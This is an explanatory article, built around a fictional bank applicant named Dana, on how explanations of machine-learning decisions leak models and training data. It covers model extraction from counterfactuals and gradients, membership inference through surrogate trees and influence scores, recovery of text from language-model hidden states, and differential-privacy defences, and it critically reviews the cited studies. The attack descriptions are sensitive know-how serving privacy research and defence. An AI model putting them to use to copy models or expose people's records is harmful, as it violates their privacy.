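The product is the number of cells into which the thresholds divide the space of possible applications. Separating L cells takes L − 1 queries, one per cut, and confirming that nothing inside a cell flips the decision takes one more query per cell. With three thresholds on each of two inputs, that makes 16 cells and 31 queries. With three thresholds on each of ten inputs, it makes about a million cells and, in the worst case, 2.1 million queries. Actual trees tend to give many neighbouring cells the same decision, so the attack usually doesn't need to separate them. Oksuz and colleagues report that it often needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding, an older attack on trees.

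The proof requires the service to return the closest possible counterfactual, to full precision, and to let the caller limit the search to a chosen region of inputs. Some tools let users fix certain inputs or restrict their ranges, because advice to become younger is useless to an applicant. But Dana's letter gives a rounded 45% and offers no way to ask a follow-up question. Otto and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues also review, recovered linear models exactly from a few counterfactuals, again assuming that the service's answers are exact.

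### Gradients and attributions

Gradients can disclose a model in even fewer queries than counterfactuals. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so one query is enough. Milli and colleagues showed that for a neural network with d inputs and one layer of h hidden units, the number of gradient queries needed grows in proportion to h log h, while the number of yes-or-no queries needed grows at least in proportion to d times h. The number of gradient queries doesn't depend on d because every gradient contains d numbers.

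They also tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. Oksuz and colleagues report that a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only the predicted digit. Each picture has 784 pixels, so 10 gradients give the copier 7,840 precise numbers, while 1,000 predictions give only 1,000 digits. For two larger networks, gradients reduced the number of queries roughly tenfold. In another attack, MEGEX, the copier has no suitable pictures and must generate them. A copy of a model for small colour photographs reached 81% accuracy after 2.5 million gradient queries, compared with 20 million using predictions alone, though a provider would surely notice either number.

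SHAP and LIME reveal the model less directly than counterfactual explanations do. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack that uses SHAP and LIME mainly to choose which records to send to the model next. With 100 queries, it closely copied a logistic regression trained on breast cancer data, but explanations of single pixels did not help it copy image models.

The risk to Dana's bank depends on how people get explanations from it. A website that scores any details a visitor types in and explains the result could receive 1,000 queries in an afternoon. Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that monitoring would help, because copying a model takes so few queries that they look like ordinary use, and a copier can spread them over several accounts. They add that a hidden watermark in the model exposes a thief only if the thief offers the copy to the public. The model is much harder to copy if the bank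 explains decisions only after a full application, with proof of identity and a credit check. Even then, someone such as a debt adviser could see hundreds of the bank's letters.

### Keeping the application from the bank

Dana may also want to find out what it would take to get a loan without showing the bank her own data. She may have a limited number of attempts, or prefer to wait until her chances are better. In *What If, But Privately*, Meel, Nomeir and colleagues (2025) designed a method called private counterfactual retrieval, which lets her find the nearest accepted case without revealing anything about herself.

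Two servers hold the same list of accepted records. Dana picks a random number Z for each of her inputs and sends a differently masked version of her record x to each server:

Q₁ = x + α₁Z and Q₂ = x + α₂Z

where α₁ and α₂ are fixed public numbers, say 1 and 2. Suppose her card use falls in band 3 and she picks Z = 5, so that the servers receive 8 and 13. For an accepted record in band 7, the first server returns (7 − 8)² = 1 and the second (7 − 13)² = 36. Dana subtracts the parts that come from her mask alone, 5² = 25 and 10² = 100, which leaves −24 and −64. Doubling the −24 and subtracting the −64 gives 16, which is the true squared distance, (7 − 3)². She does this for every record on the list and picks the closest. A further protocol lets her fetch that record without the servers learning which one she took.

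In the full scheme the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number, so a masked value could stand for any card use. The servers also add random numbers that they share with each other, so from each pair of answers Dana learns only the distance. For 30 inputs and 40,000 accepted records, the search sends only about 80,000 numbers in total, nearly all of them to Dana.

The guarantee fails if the two servers cooperate. Anyone who sees both the 8 and the 13 can subtract them, get Z = 5 and recover Dana's 3. Dana therefore cannot rely on the scheme if the bank runs both servers. Even with separate servers, the scheme protects her data only during the enquiry, because the bank will see it if she goes on to apply. The scheme needs a third server if she wants to keep some of her inputs fixed without revealing which ones.

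The method also reveals information about the list. In the basic version, Dana learns her distance to every accepted record, not only the closest. Meel and colleagues offer two variants that reveal less, one of which gives only the differences between distances. All three versions end by giving her one complete record from the list. If the list consists of past borrowers, she then has a real person's details, as Lisa had Fiona's. The bank could instead fill the list with artificial cases that its model accepts, since the calculation works on any list of records.

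## What interpretability results reveal about training data

Dana's letter explains one decision. The bank's regulator may instead want a summary of the whole lending model, and an engineer may want to know which past borrowers did most to raise Dana's risk to 38%. In a field called interpretability, researchers study the numbers inside language models. The results often reach people who would never see the training data.

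| Result | What it contains | Who normally sees it | What researchers recovered from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global surrogate | A simple model that imitates the whole model | Anyone, once the provider publishes it | Signs of who was in the training data |
| Influence scores | How much each training record affected the model | The provider's engineers | Signs of who was in the training data |
| Text tracing | Training documents that match a model's answer | Any user of the service | The documents themselves |
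| Activation differences | How further training changed the model's internal numbers | Anyone who can download both versions | The subject of the training data |
| Hidden states | The internal numbers for one text | Engineers, and anyone with their logs | That text, word for word |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Internal patterns tied to a kind of data | Researchers with access to the model's internals | The kind of data, such as email addresses |

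So far, activation differences and sparse autoencoder features have exposed only a topic or a type of data. The other results can expose individual people, but hidden states expose the text someone typed into the model, which may not have been in the training data.

### A simple copy of the whole model

A global surrogate such as the bank's one-page decision tree can reveal information about who was in the training data, even though it names nobody. In *Evaluating the Privacy Exposure of Interpretable Global and Local Explainers*, Naretto, Monreale and Giannotti (2025) measured how much more such trees reveal than the models they summarise. They trained random forests and neural networks on three tables: census incomes (Adult), 150,000 bank customers labelled as good or bad creditors, and artificial data. They then summarised each model with TREPAN, which adds extra records to the original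 training data, labels all the records using the model, and fits a tree to the labels. The original training records therefore influence the tree both through the model and directly.

The same membership attacks were run against both the model and its tree. In one test, the attacker knew only how many inputs the data had. On Adult, an attack using confidence scores found 36% of the random forest's training records when it targeted the forest and 77% when it targeted the tree. For the neural network, the figures were 32% and 76%.

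Those percentages don't show on their own how well the attack works, because an attack that flags everybody finds 100% of the members. Naretto and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged people who were members, instead of the false-positive rate, and precision was similar for the forest (77%) and the tree (79%). If half of the tested records were members, then out of 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the attack flagged 360 members and about 110 non-members for the forest, and 770 members and about 200 non-members for the tree. That would be a large gain for the attacker. But if four in five of the tested records were members, flagging people at random would achieve about the same precision, and the tree would only have made the attack flag more people.

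The gap also shrinks when the attack on the original model is better. One attack needs only the model's final answers and checks how often they stay the same after small changes to a record, since answers about training records tend to be more stable. On the bank customers, it found 78% of the forest's training records directly and 80% through the tree. For the neural network, the figures were 74% and 78%. On Adult, the gap for the neural network was still wide, at 52% and 77%. A published tree probably leaks at least as much as the model it summarises, and sometimes much more, but these experiments don't establish how much more.

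Explanations of single decisions did better. Naretto and colleagues also tested LORE, which fits a small tree around one person's record and turns it into rules. Its trees mostly leaked about as much as the model or less. However, the attack improved as they explained more records, levelling off after about 80. With enough local trees, an attacker can start to approximate a global one.

According to Oksuz and colleagues, the leak depends on how closely the surrogate follows the model and how much it overfits. The bank could publish a shallow tree and require every branch to cover at least a few hundred past borrowers, so that no branch describes a single unusual person. This is a sensible precaution, though Naretto and colleagues did not test it.

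### Scores for each training record

A bank engineer who suspects that bad data caused Dana's refusal can use training-data attribution, which means tracing a model's output to the training records that influenced it. The standard tool is the influence function. It estimates how the model's error on a record z would change if a training record z′ had counted slightly more during training:

influence(z′, z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z′)

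L is the model's error on a record, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of that error, which describes how the error changes as the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) change. H describes how the average error over all training records curves around the trained parameters. The score is large when changing the same parameters strongly affects the error on both records. The formula assumes that the error has a single lowest point, which isn't true for neural networks, so their scores are approximations.

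With these scores, the engineer could list the ten past borrowers whose records most raised Dana's predicted risk and check their files for mistakes. Anyone who sees the list learns, without any attack, that these borrowers were in the training data, so the bank should treat the list like an extract from the files.

An influence score can also reveal that a person's record was in the training data, even without a list of influential records. *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions* (Cohen and Giryes, 2022) describes an attack based on self-influence, a measure of how much a record affects the model's error on that same record. A model makes almost no error on a record it has learned, so the record has little effect on the parameters and its self-influence is close to zero. New records can score very far from zero. The attack flags a record as training data if the model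 classifies it correctly and its score falls within a narrow band.

Cohen and Giryes tested a membership inference attack on image classifiers. With a model trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack recognised every training photograph, but it also wrongly flagged about 45% of the photographs not used in training. On CIFAR-100 it wrongly flagged 10% of them.

Access to the inside of the model helped only with the smaller training set. With 5,000 training photographs from CIFAR-10, the self-influence attack was right 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the best attack using only the model's answers. With 25,000 photographs, the figures were 78% and 79%. The models were also badly overfitted. The larger CIFAR-10 model classified every training photograph correctly but only 77% of new ones. Influence scores from a lender's model might reveal less, but Cohen and Giryes did not test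 the attack on tables of personal data.

The attack needs the model's parameters, which an outsider submitting applications doesn't have. The risk is greater when the provider shares scores with a contractor or includes them in a report about the model.

### Tools that show the training text

Influence functions are too slow for a language model trained on trillions of words, so *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches for matching text instead. The tool, which the Allen Institute for AI offers to users of its open OLMo models, highlights passages in the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows the documents that contain them. For one of the models, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in about four and a half seconds per answer.

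The tool searches a presorted index of the training data. Starting at each position in the answer, it finds the longest passage that occurs in the index, and it discards any passages that lie inside a longer one. It keeps the rarest passages, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. The user can read up to 500 tokens of context. In one example, the model writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the user can open a training document with the same words and follow a link to the original web page.

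This tool discloses training data on purpose. The OLMo models' training data is already public, so the tool mainly makes it much easier to search. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that the tool could expose personal information more easily, but they don't measure how often it does. The warning is worth taking seriously because the tool prioritizes rare passages, and a person's name next to a phone number is rarer than almost any ordinary sentence. If Dana's bank trained a chatbot on old customer letters and added a tool like this, one customer could read another's letter.

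A match between a model's answer and a training document does not prove that the model memorised that document, because a model can produce a common sentence without having memorised any particular document that contains it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the matches as a way to identify memorised content. The developers of the matching tool are more cautious and say that a retrieved document should not count as a cause of the answer, which is the better-supported reading.

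The absence of a match also proves little. In preliminary tests on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace could no longer trace the source after variables were renamed, because each new name breaks the exact match. It did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did. If a chatbot paraphrased Petra's complaint, she could search for her own words and find nothing.

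### The subject of the fine-tuning data

Organisations often fine-tune a public language model on their own documents. Anyone who can download both the original and the fine-tuned model can compare them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) asked whether this comparison reveals what the documents were about.

Researchers gave a language model and its fine-tuned version the same 10,000 web texts, all unrelated to the fine-tuning. For the first five tokens of each text, they recorded the activations, the numbers that a middle layer of the model computes, and subtracted one version's from the other's. They averaged the differences at each token position and used the model to translate each average into words. At the most revealing of the five positions, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words related to the subject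 of the fine-tuning, depending on the model.

They also added the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it wrote, which pushed it towards its training material. When they asked a model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

To measure how much this reveals, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to identify the subject of the fine-tuning. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad subject for 30 of 33 test models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions. Specific facts from the data were harder to get. The first agent described the data in close detail for 30% of the models, and the chat-only agent did so for 1%.

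Minder and colleagues did not try to recover individual documents, and the method is poorly suited to it. An average difference keeps what the fine-tuning documents have in common and loses details that vary between them, such as a customer's name or debt. But the subject they share can itself be sensitive. If a clinic released a model whose traces pointed to addiction treatment, anyone who knew that a patient's notes were in the data would learn what the patient was treated for.

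The test models' training data was also unusually easy to infer, because each model had learned from documents on a single theme. Twenty of the 33 had learned invented facts from synthetic documents. Broad chat training left few or no traces, and more realistic training on one field left weaker ones. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten on the theme also weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably do more than roughly guess the subject. However, mixing in unrelated text made some models learn the intended material less well.

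Hiding the subject doesn't protect the individual records, though. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, measure what a model has memorised from particular records by splitting the data in half and training one model on each half. For a sensitive detail that appears only in the first half, such as a phone number, they compute

advantage = log p₁(detail) − log p₂(detail)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to the detail. Both models learn the patterns that the halves share, so those cancel out. Whatever remains comes from the record itself.

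In one test, researchers trained a model to diagnose medical cases, each with an invented patient number. They then removed the case and asked for the diagnosis from the number alone, so the model could answer correctly only from memory. Memorisation kept growing long after the model had stopped improving on new cases. Stopping training when that improvement ended prevented much of the memorisation, but helped least with rare, unpredictable details in otherwise easy text.

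If a bank trained a model on customer letters mixed with plenty of ordinary web text, an activation comparison might therefore not reveal what the letters were about, even if the model had memorised phone numbers from them. Neither team tested this combination, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat missing traces as evidence that the records are safe.

### Text recovered from hidden states

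A language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes for one particular text, are much more revealing than an average over thousands of texts. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that, for standard language models with random starting parameters and ordinary training, two different texts produce different hidden states with probability one. Many people had assumed that the original wording was lost because a model does so much rounding off and combining as it processes text. The paper also reports comparing 100,000 texts in pairs, about five billion comparisons, and finding no two with the same final state.

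The wording is therefore recoverable in principle, and they recovered it. The state at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so their algorithm can identify the tokens one at a time. On GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, it recovered all 100 test texts exactly, at 20 tokens each, in an average of 28 seconds. Ten of the texts were random strings of tokens, so it wasn't relying on guesses about plausible sentences. It also recovered every 10-token text from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, in an average of about two and nine minutes respectively.

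Nikolaou and colleagues prove that recovery still works when the states contain errors, as long as the error at each position is less than half the distance between the states of the two most similar candidate tokens. Rounding the stored numbers slightly is therefore unlikely to protect anyone.

The algorithm recovers text that someone gave the model to process. If Dana's bank runs her complaint through a language model and keeps the hidden states, those states reveal her complaint, but nothing here shows that they reveal the letters the model was trained on. The algorithm needs a copy of the model and the states at every position in one layer. The proof implies that the state at the last position is enough to determine the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to later work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a follow-up on GPT-2, also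 starts from the states at every position and describes the remaining problem as computing the one correct answer efficiently.

Engineers may store hidden states to speed up a service, and researchers may share them for others to study. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that both groups are handling users' own words and should protect the states as they would the text. They contrast their view with a 2024 opinion from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, which held that a language model's parameters are not personal data because training turns records into abstract representations. That opinion does not cover the states that a model computes from a user's message. Courts and regulators do not have to accept the argument, but if anyone with the model can read Dana's complaint from a file, it is hard to see how that file would not be personal data.

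### Features tied to personal data

Some researchers use interpretability to stop language models from leaking personal data. They look for where a model represents the data and switch off that representation. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as email addresses.

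In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on Enron emails and then prompted them for people's email addresses. They found the layer whose activations best distinguished text with email addresses from text without them, and trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer. When they suppressed the features most active on addresses, the leakage rate fell from 5.15% to as low as 0.0%, and the models kept more than 99.4% of their performance on other tasks.

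These features respond to email addresses as a type of data. Publishing a feature reveals that the model represents such addresses, but not whose addresses it has memorised. Publishing the texts that activate the feature as well could reveal somebody's address. The method acts only while the model is writing and leaves the parameters unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the model can run the model without the protection.

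It is also doubtful that the features mark where the addresses are stored. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, tested this with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on synthetic medical notes containing names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses. At each position in the text, they changed the activation h to

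h′ = h + α · z · d

where z is how active the chosen feature is, d is its direction, and α is −2, which pushes the activation the opposite way. They then repeated the experiment with pushes of the same size in random directions. If the feature really controls the personal data, the random push should do much less.

Lee and colleagues ran this test on three layers of each model and four kinds of personal data, 36 cases in all. In 17 of them, suppressing the feature made the model clearly less likely to produce the right name or number, which would count as success by the usual standard. They also required the correct answer to drop in the model's ranking of possible answers, and both effects to be at least five times as large as with a random push. One case passed, and three did when they lowered the requirement from five times to twice.

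In one layer of the Gemma model, the random pushes hid patients' names better than the chosen feature did in all 50 test pairs. In the one case that passed, for names in a Llama model, accuracy on general and medical question tests fell by at most one point. In two of the failed cases it fell by between 12 and 34 points, so the push was probably damaging the model generally. Lee and colleagues then chose features without looking at their effect on the answer, and 146 of 150 had about the same effect as a random push.

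*PrivacyScalpel* measured its 0.0% rate of leaked addresses on different models, and these findings don't make that figure wrong. Lee and colleagues did not rerun the experiment, and their tests used synthetic notes and one size of autoencoder. But if an equally strong random push would also have stopped the leaks, the low rate is little evidence of whether a differently worded request would bring the addresses back. A provider that relies on such a feature should run the random comparison first and, whatever the result, assume that the addresses are still in the model's parameters.

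## Adding noise with differential privacy

Differential privacy makes the result of a calculation partly random, which limits how much the result can depend on any one record. This limit is guaranteed to hold whatever attack an outsider uses. Suppressing a feature inside a model and DeepLeak's clipping and noise both lack such a guarantee.

### What epsilon limits

Suppose Dana's bank runs some calculation M on its 40,000 files, such as training a model or averaging some attributions. Now imagine the same calculation on the same files without Petra's. The calculation is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

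Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

At ε = 0 the two probabilities are equal, so the result reveals nothing about Petra or anyone else in the files, which makes it useless. A larger ε allows the probabilities to differ more. Many practical methods use a looser version that adds a tiny number, δ, to the right-hand side. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, describe δ as the probability that the guarantee fails.

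The formula puts a ceiling on membership inference. An attacker has to decide which results to treat as a sign that Petra's record was in the data. Let S be those results. If her record was there, the probability on the left is the chance of correctly flagging her. The probability on the right is the chance of flagging her when it was not. So

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate

With an epsilon of 1.2, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 1% can find at most about 3.3% of the members, because e^ε is about 3.3. That guarantee would rule out the attack that found 8.2% of members from DiCE-kdtree's counterfactuals.

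The ceiling rises quickly with epsilon. At a 1% false-positive rate, it is 20% for an epsilon of 3 and close to 100% for an epsilon of 4.6. Companies often use even larger values. Manna and Sett cite work by Lowy and colleagues, who argue that the worst case assumes an attacker who knows nearly all the training data, and that an epsilon of 7 or more can still stop existing attacks. This fits the results for the fine-tuned image models, where attacks barely beat guessing even at an epsilon of 8. But at such values, the evidence of privacy is mostly that known attacks have failed, which is also the only evidence DeepLeak offers.

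The guarantee also covers one record at a time. A borrower with three loans in the data has three records, so the bank has to multiply epsilon by three to get the guarantee for all of them together.

### One letter or a thousand

The simplest way to get the guarantee is the Laplace mechanism, which adds a random number to the exact result f(D):

M(D) = f(D) + Laplace(Δ/ε)

The sensitivity Δ is the most that f can change when one record changes. Laplace noise of scale b has an average size of b, and the probability of drawing a value near x is proportional to e^(−|x|/b). If changing one record shifts the exact result by Δ, the probability of any given output changes by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b), which equals e^ε when b = Δ/ε.

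Dana's card use added 13 points to her risk, or 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the bank clips every attribution to between −1 and 1 and wants to hide the contents of her application at an epsilon of 1.2. Replacing her application with another could change the number by as much as 2, so the noise needs a scale of 2/1.2 = 1.67. On average, the noise would be 13 times as large as the 0.13, and in 46% of letters the card use would appear to have lowered her risk. Releasing all four numbers in her letter at the same epsilon would require a scale of 6.67.

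Suppose a regulator asks for the average card-use attribution of 1,000 refused applicants. Replacing one applicant moves the average by at most 2/1,000, so a noise scale of 0.00167 is enough. The regulator's answer is off by about a sixth of a percentage point, and each applicant has the same protection that made Dana's letter useless.

Differential privacy therefore works well for facts about many people and badly for facts about one person, and an explanation draws on both. The bank can add the noise to the model's training, to the computation that produces the explanation from other customers' records, or to the finished explanation, and each choice protects different people.

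### Noise during training

A model normally learns by adjusting its parameters θ, step by step, to reduce its error on a small batch of records. The usual private method, DP-SGD, changes each step. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, gives the new rule as

θ ← θ − λ · [ (1/B) Σ clip(gᵢ) + (σC/B) · ξ ]

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the error on record i, B is the number of records in the batch and λ is the step size. Clipping shrinks any gradient longer than C to length C, which limits how much any one borrower's record can change the model in a step. The last term adds bell-curve noise ξ, and σ sets the amount. Each step uses some of the privacy budget, the total epsilon the bank allows, and no more is used after training ends.

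A model tends to make larger errors on members of small groups, so their gradients are longer and clipping shortens them more. Cresswell names this as the main reason private training often widens the accuracy gap between groups.

DP-SGD is attractive for explanations because of the post-processing rule. Any further calculation on a differentially private result keeps the same guarantee, because an attacker who had the result could have done that calculation themselves. Once the bank has a private model, it can use it to explain a million decisions without using any more of the privacy budget.

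The rule holds only if the further calculation does not go back to the data. SHAP does go back if the bank uses real past borrowers as the comparison group, and so do counterfactual methods that copy values from training records. This probably explains much of a worrying result from February 2026. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026), which ran the attacks on EEG data, retrained its models with differential privacy and attacked them again. At an epsilon of 3, the attack was right 27% of the time without counterfactuals and 79% with them. In a variant that also trained on fewer records, the share of members who stayed hidden at an epsilon of 10 fell from 56% to 9% once the attacker saw counterfactuals.

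They conclude that explanations can substantially undermine the protection that private training provides. But they generated their counterfactuals by running NICE, which looks up real records, on the training data, and the model's privacy guarantee doesn't cover that step. The size of the effect is also unclear, because an attacker who answers a yes-or-no question correctly 27% of the time would be right 73% of the time after reversing every answer.

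Private training does not protect the record being explained, because the provider still computes the explanation from that record without adding noise, as in Lena's case. It also does not hide the model, because a copier can learn a private model's boundary from its counterfactuals as easily as any other model's. The past borrowers stay protected even if someone copies the model, because copying is just a further calculation on a result that is already private.

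### Noise in the records behind the explanation

Some explanations need other people's records. Patel, Shokri and Zick (2020), in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy*, designed a method for those people. Like LIME, it explains Dana's application z by finding a list of weights φ that imitates the model around her. The weights minimise

(1/m) Σ α(d) · [φ·(x − z) − f(x)]²

where x runs over m reference records, f(x) is the model's decision on x, d is the distance between x and z, and α gives more say to records close to Dana's. The software starts from some φ and improves it in small steps. A record at distance d can push a step by at most 2·α(d)·d·(d + 1)/m, given their limits on φ and f. They therefore allow only weightings in which α(d) is at most 1/(2d(d + 1)), so that no push exceeds 1/m, and they add bell-curve noise to every step.

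Because the largest push is 1/m, the necessary noise shrinks as the number of reference records grows. Patel and colleagues had about 1.5 million census records and 8.8 million film reviews. On the reviews, at an epsilon of 0.1, their method and LIME agreed on an average of 3.9 of the five most influential words. However, the same method failed on Toma and Kikuchi's film review. Dana's bank has only 40,000 reference records, so it would need about 37 times as much noise as the census experiment for the same epsilon and number of steps.

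Each new explanation requires reading the reference records again, which uses more of the budget. Patel and colleagues reduce this use by reusing earlier explanations. If a new application is close enough to one the software has already explained, it returns the old explanation without using any budget. Otherwise it starts from the earlier explanation that seems to fit best, chosen with some randomness, and improves it. The software could take up to 300 steps per explanation, but on the census data it needed all 300 for only 73 of 4,500. Most of the budget went on the first hundred or so explanations. Once the budget runs out, the software stops reading the reference records and fits new explanations to the old questions and their noisy answers. These explanations are less accurate, but the bank can produce as many as it likes.

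This design suits a single outsider who asks all the questions, because seeing their own questions again teaches them nothing. At a bank, though, the old questions are other applicants' files. After the privacy budget ran out, Omar's application could affect Dana's explanation with no noise to hide it. A reused explanation would also belong to someone who resembles Dana, so it would not help her find the mistake in her own credit history.

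On its own, the method gives the training records very little protection. One training record can change the model's decisions on all m reference records, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change in one of them. Patel and colleagues prove a guarantee for the training data that weakens in proportion to m. With 40,000 reference records and an epsilon of 0.1 for the reference data, the epsilon for the training data is in the thousands. They also show that no such method can do much better in general, because a model could reverse every decision depending on whether one person was in the training data. The bank would still need to train the model privately.

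### Noise in the finished explanation

Adding noise to the finished explanation can in principle also hide the record being explained. Gul and Homayounvala tested this on card fraud in *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (August 2026). They used 10,000 transactions, half of them fraudulent, and simulated three banks using federated learning, which trains a joint model without pooling customers' records. They computed SHAP values for 40 inputs, clipped each list of values to a length of 0.8 and added Laplace noise at a stated epsilon of 1.2. For comparison, they instead added the same noise to the numbers stored in the model's decision trees. The detection score below has a maximum of 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

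| Version | Fraud detection | Attack accuracy | Top ten inputs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central model, no noise | 0.901 | 61.7% | 10 |
| Joint model, no noise | 0.899 | 51.6% | 10 |
| Joint model, noise on SHAP values | 0.899 | 49.8% | 8 |
| Joint model, noise inside the trees | 0.504 | 49.9% | 7 |

Gul and Homayounvala conclude that noise should be added to the explanation, not the model. The table only weakly supports this. The joint model leaked almost nothing before they added any noise. Its 51.6% result came from 1,200 test cases, so the difference from 50% could easily be due to chance. They also report only one run, and their attacker did not adapt to the noise.

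The stated epsilon also looks too low. The Laplace mechanism has to account for the total change across all 40 numbers, and two lists clipped to a length of 0.8 can differ by about 10 in total. Hiding a change that large at an epsilon of 1.2 takes noise with a scale of 8.4. The paper's description suggests a scale of about 0.67, which would give an epsilon of about 15. Even that noise is several times as large as the clipped SHAP values, which average at most 0.13 in size. The eight surviving inputs therefore most likely describe a ranking averaged over many transactions, and the explanation of any one transaction would be mostly noise.

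Manna and Sett also tried adding noise to the finished explanation, a heatmap showing which parts of a chest X-ray led to a diagnosis. They averaged the pixels in blocks of 14 by 14 before adding the noise, and the doctors they consulted found the results useful at an epsilon of 4 or more. But their guarantee only covers heatmaps that differ in at most 16 pixels, so it can hide a small detail of a patient's heatmap but not the whole heatmap.

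Private recourse applies the same idea to advice about what to change. Huang, Swoopes and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models*, tested two versions with logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input. Training the model privately on 5,000 home-equity credit records cut its accuracy on new cases from 85% to 56% at an epsilon of 1, little better than a coin toss. The other version leaves the model alone and adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the predicted probability. The software then turns the noisy probability into a noisy score f′ and computes the advice as

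change = (s − f′) / ‖w‖² · w

where s is the score needed for approval and w is the list of the model's weights. With this version, an attack that looks only at the size of the recommended change did no better than guessing, and the model kept its accuracy.

Contrary to what Huang and colleagues argue, the post-processing rule does not make the advice private, because the last step uses the exact weights, which come straight from the training data. Every piece of advice points in exactly the direction of the weight vector w, so anybody who reads one learns how the weights compare with each other. The noise is also very large for an individual. At an epsilon of 1, it would move Dana's 38% risk below the bank's 25% limit in 44% of cases, and the software would then base its advice on a score that already qualifies her for the loan.

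### Whether private models still give good explanations

Manna and Sett conclude that privately trained models and standard explanation methods are incompatible, but Ezzeddine and colleagues found that private training had little effect on the quality of counterfactuals. Three other studies reached conclusions between these two or addressed different questions. Oliveira, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Explainable Federated Learning*, trained decision trees to predict home energy use. Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, studied random forests. Dhaini, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *When Explainability Meets Privacy*, added noise to texts before training language models on them.

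| Study | Data | Epsilon | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manna and Sett | Chest X-rays | 0.4 to 10 | Agreement with an ordinary model's explanation | At most 0.32 out of 1 |
| Ezzeddine and colleagues | EEG, Wi-Fi signals | 1 to 10 | Size of the change a counterfactual asks for | Mostly stable |
| Oliveira and colleagues | Home energy use | 0.01 and up | Order of the most important inputs | Clear changes at 0.01 |
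| Allana and colleagues | Income, credit, crime, students | 0.001 to 1 | Overlap in the inputs named | 0.39 to 0.87 with 10 trees, 0.88 to 1 with 1,000 |
| Dhaini and colleagues | Reviews, news | 1 per word to 1,500 per text | Whether explanations match the model | Usually a loss, sometimes none |

These results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Manna and Sett test whether a private model's explanations match an ordinary model's, and Ezzeddine and colleagues test whether the changes a private model recommends stay small. Both findings could be true of the same bank. An ordinary model's advice to Dana might be to cut her card use, and a private model's might be to wait for a longer credit history, with changes of the same size. An inaccurate model can also recommend small changes. On the Wi-Fi data, where the task was to identify which building a signal came from, accuracy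 fell from 100% to 40% at an epsilon of 1. On the EEG data it fell from 96% to 82%.

The X-ray result is harder to dismiss, because the private networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones and Manna and Sett compared only cases where both gave the same diagnosis. For two of the five explanation methods, the private and ordinary networks disagreed more than 45% of the time about whether a pixel counted for or against the diagnosis. Manna and Sett traced this to how the networks respond to small changes. The two kinds of network processed the pictures in partly similar ways, but knowing the effect of a small change inside one barely helped predict its effect inside the other.

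However, agreement was poor at every epsilon from 0.4 to 10. If the noise were the main cause, agreement should have improved as the noise decreased. Two ordinary networks that start from different random numbers can also give different heatmaps, so a comparison with a second ordinary network would have shown how much of the gap comes from privacy. Patel and colleagues found that the amount of noise did affect explanations of private models that recognise facial expressions. At an epsilon of 0.5, the important pixels were scattered at random, but the area around the lips began to stand out as epsilon increased.

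The studies of trees are less reassuring than they look. Oliveira and colleagues call the effect of an epsilon of 0.01 minor, with an error only 1.18% higher, yet the order of the important inputs changed, and the outdoor temperature dropped out of the main reasons for one prediction. Their published algorithm picks each split of a tree at random, with a probability proportional to

e^(ε · gain / (2Δ))

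where the gain measures how much the split improves the predictions. It does not show how the budget adds up over many splits, trees and rounds, so 0.01 is probably not the guarantee for the whole model.

Allana and colleagues used forests whose trees split on inputs and values chosen at random, so only the final answer at the end of each branch depends on the data. This explains why the explanations differed from their non-private versions by about the same amount at every epsilon. The private and non-private forests probably differ mainly because their random trees differ. With 1,000 trees, the overlap between private and non-private explanations was close to 1, but the explanations were so long that they shared most of the inputs anyway.

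The models were also weak. Without noise, they were right about 76% of the time on the income data and 78% on the credit data, which is what a model would score by giving everybody the more common answer. Membership inference succeeded against only one of the four forests without noise, the one trained on the student data, and private training stopped it there.
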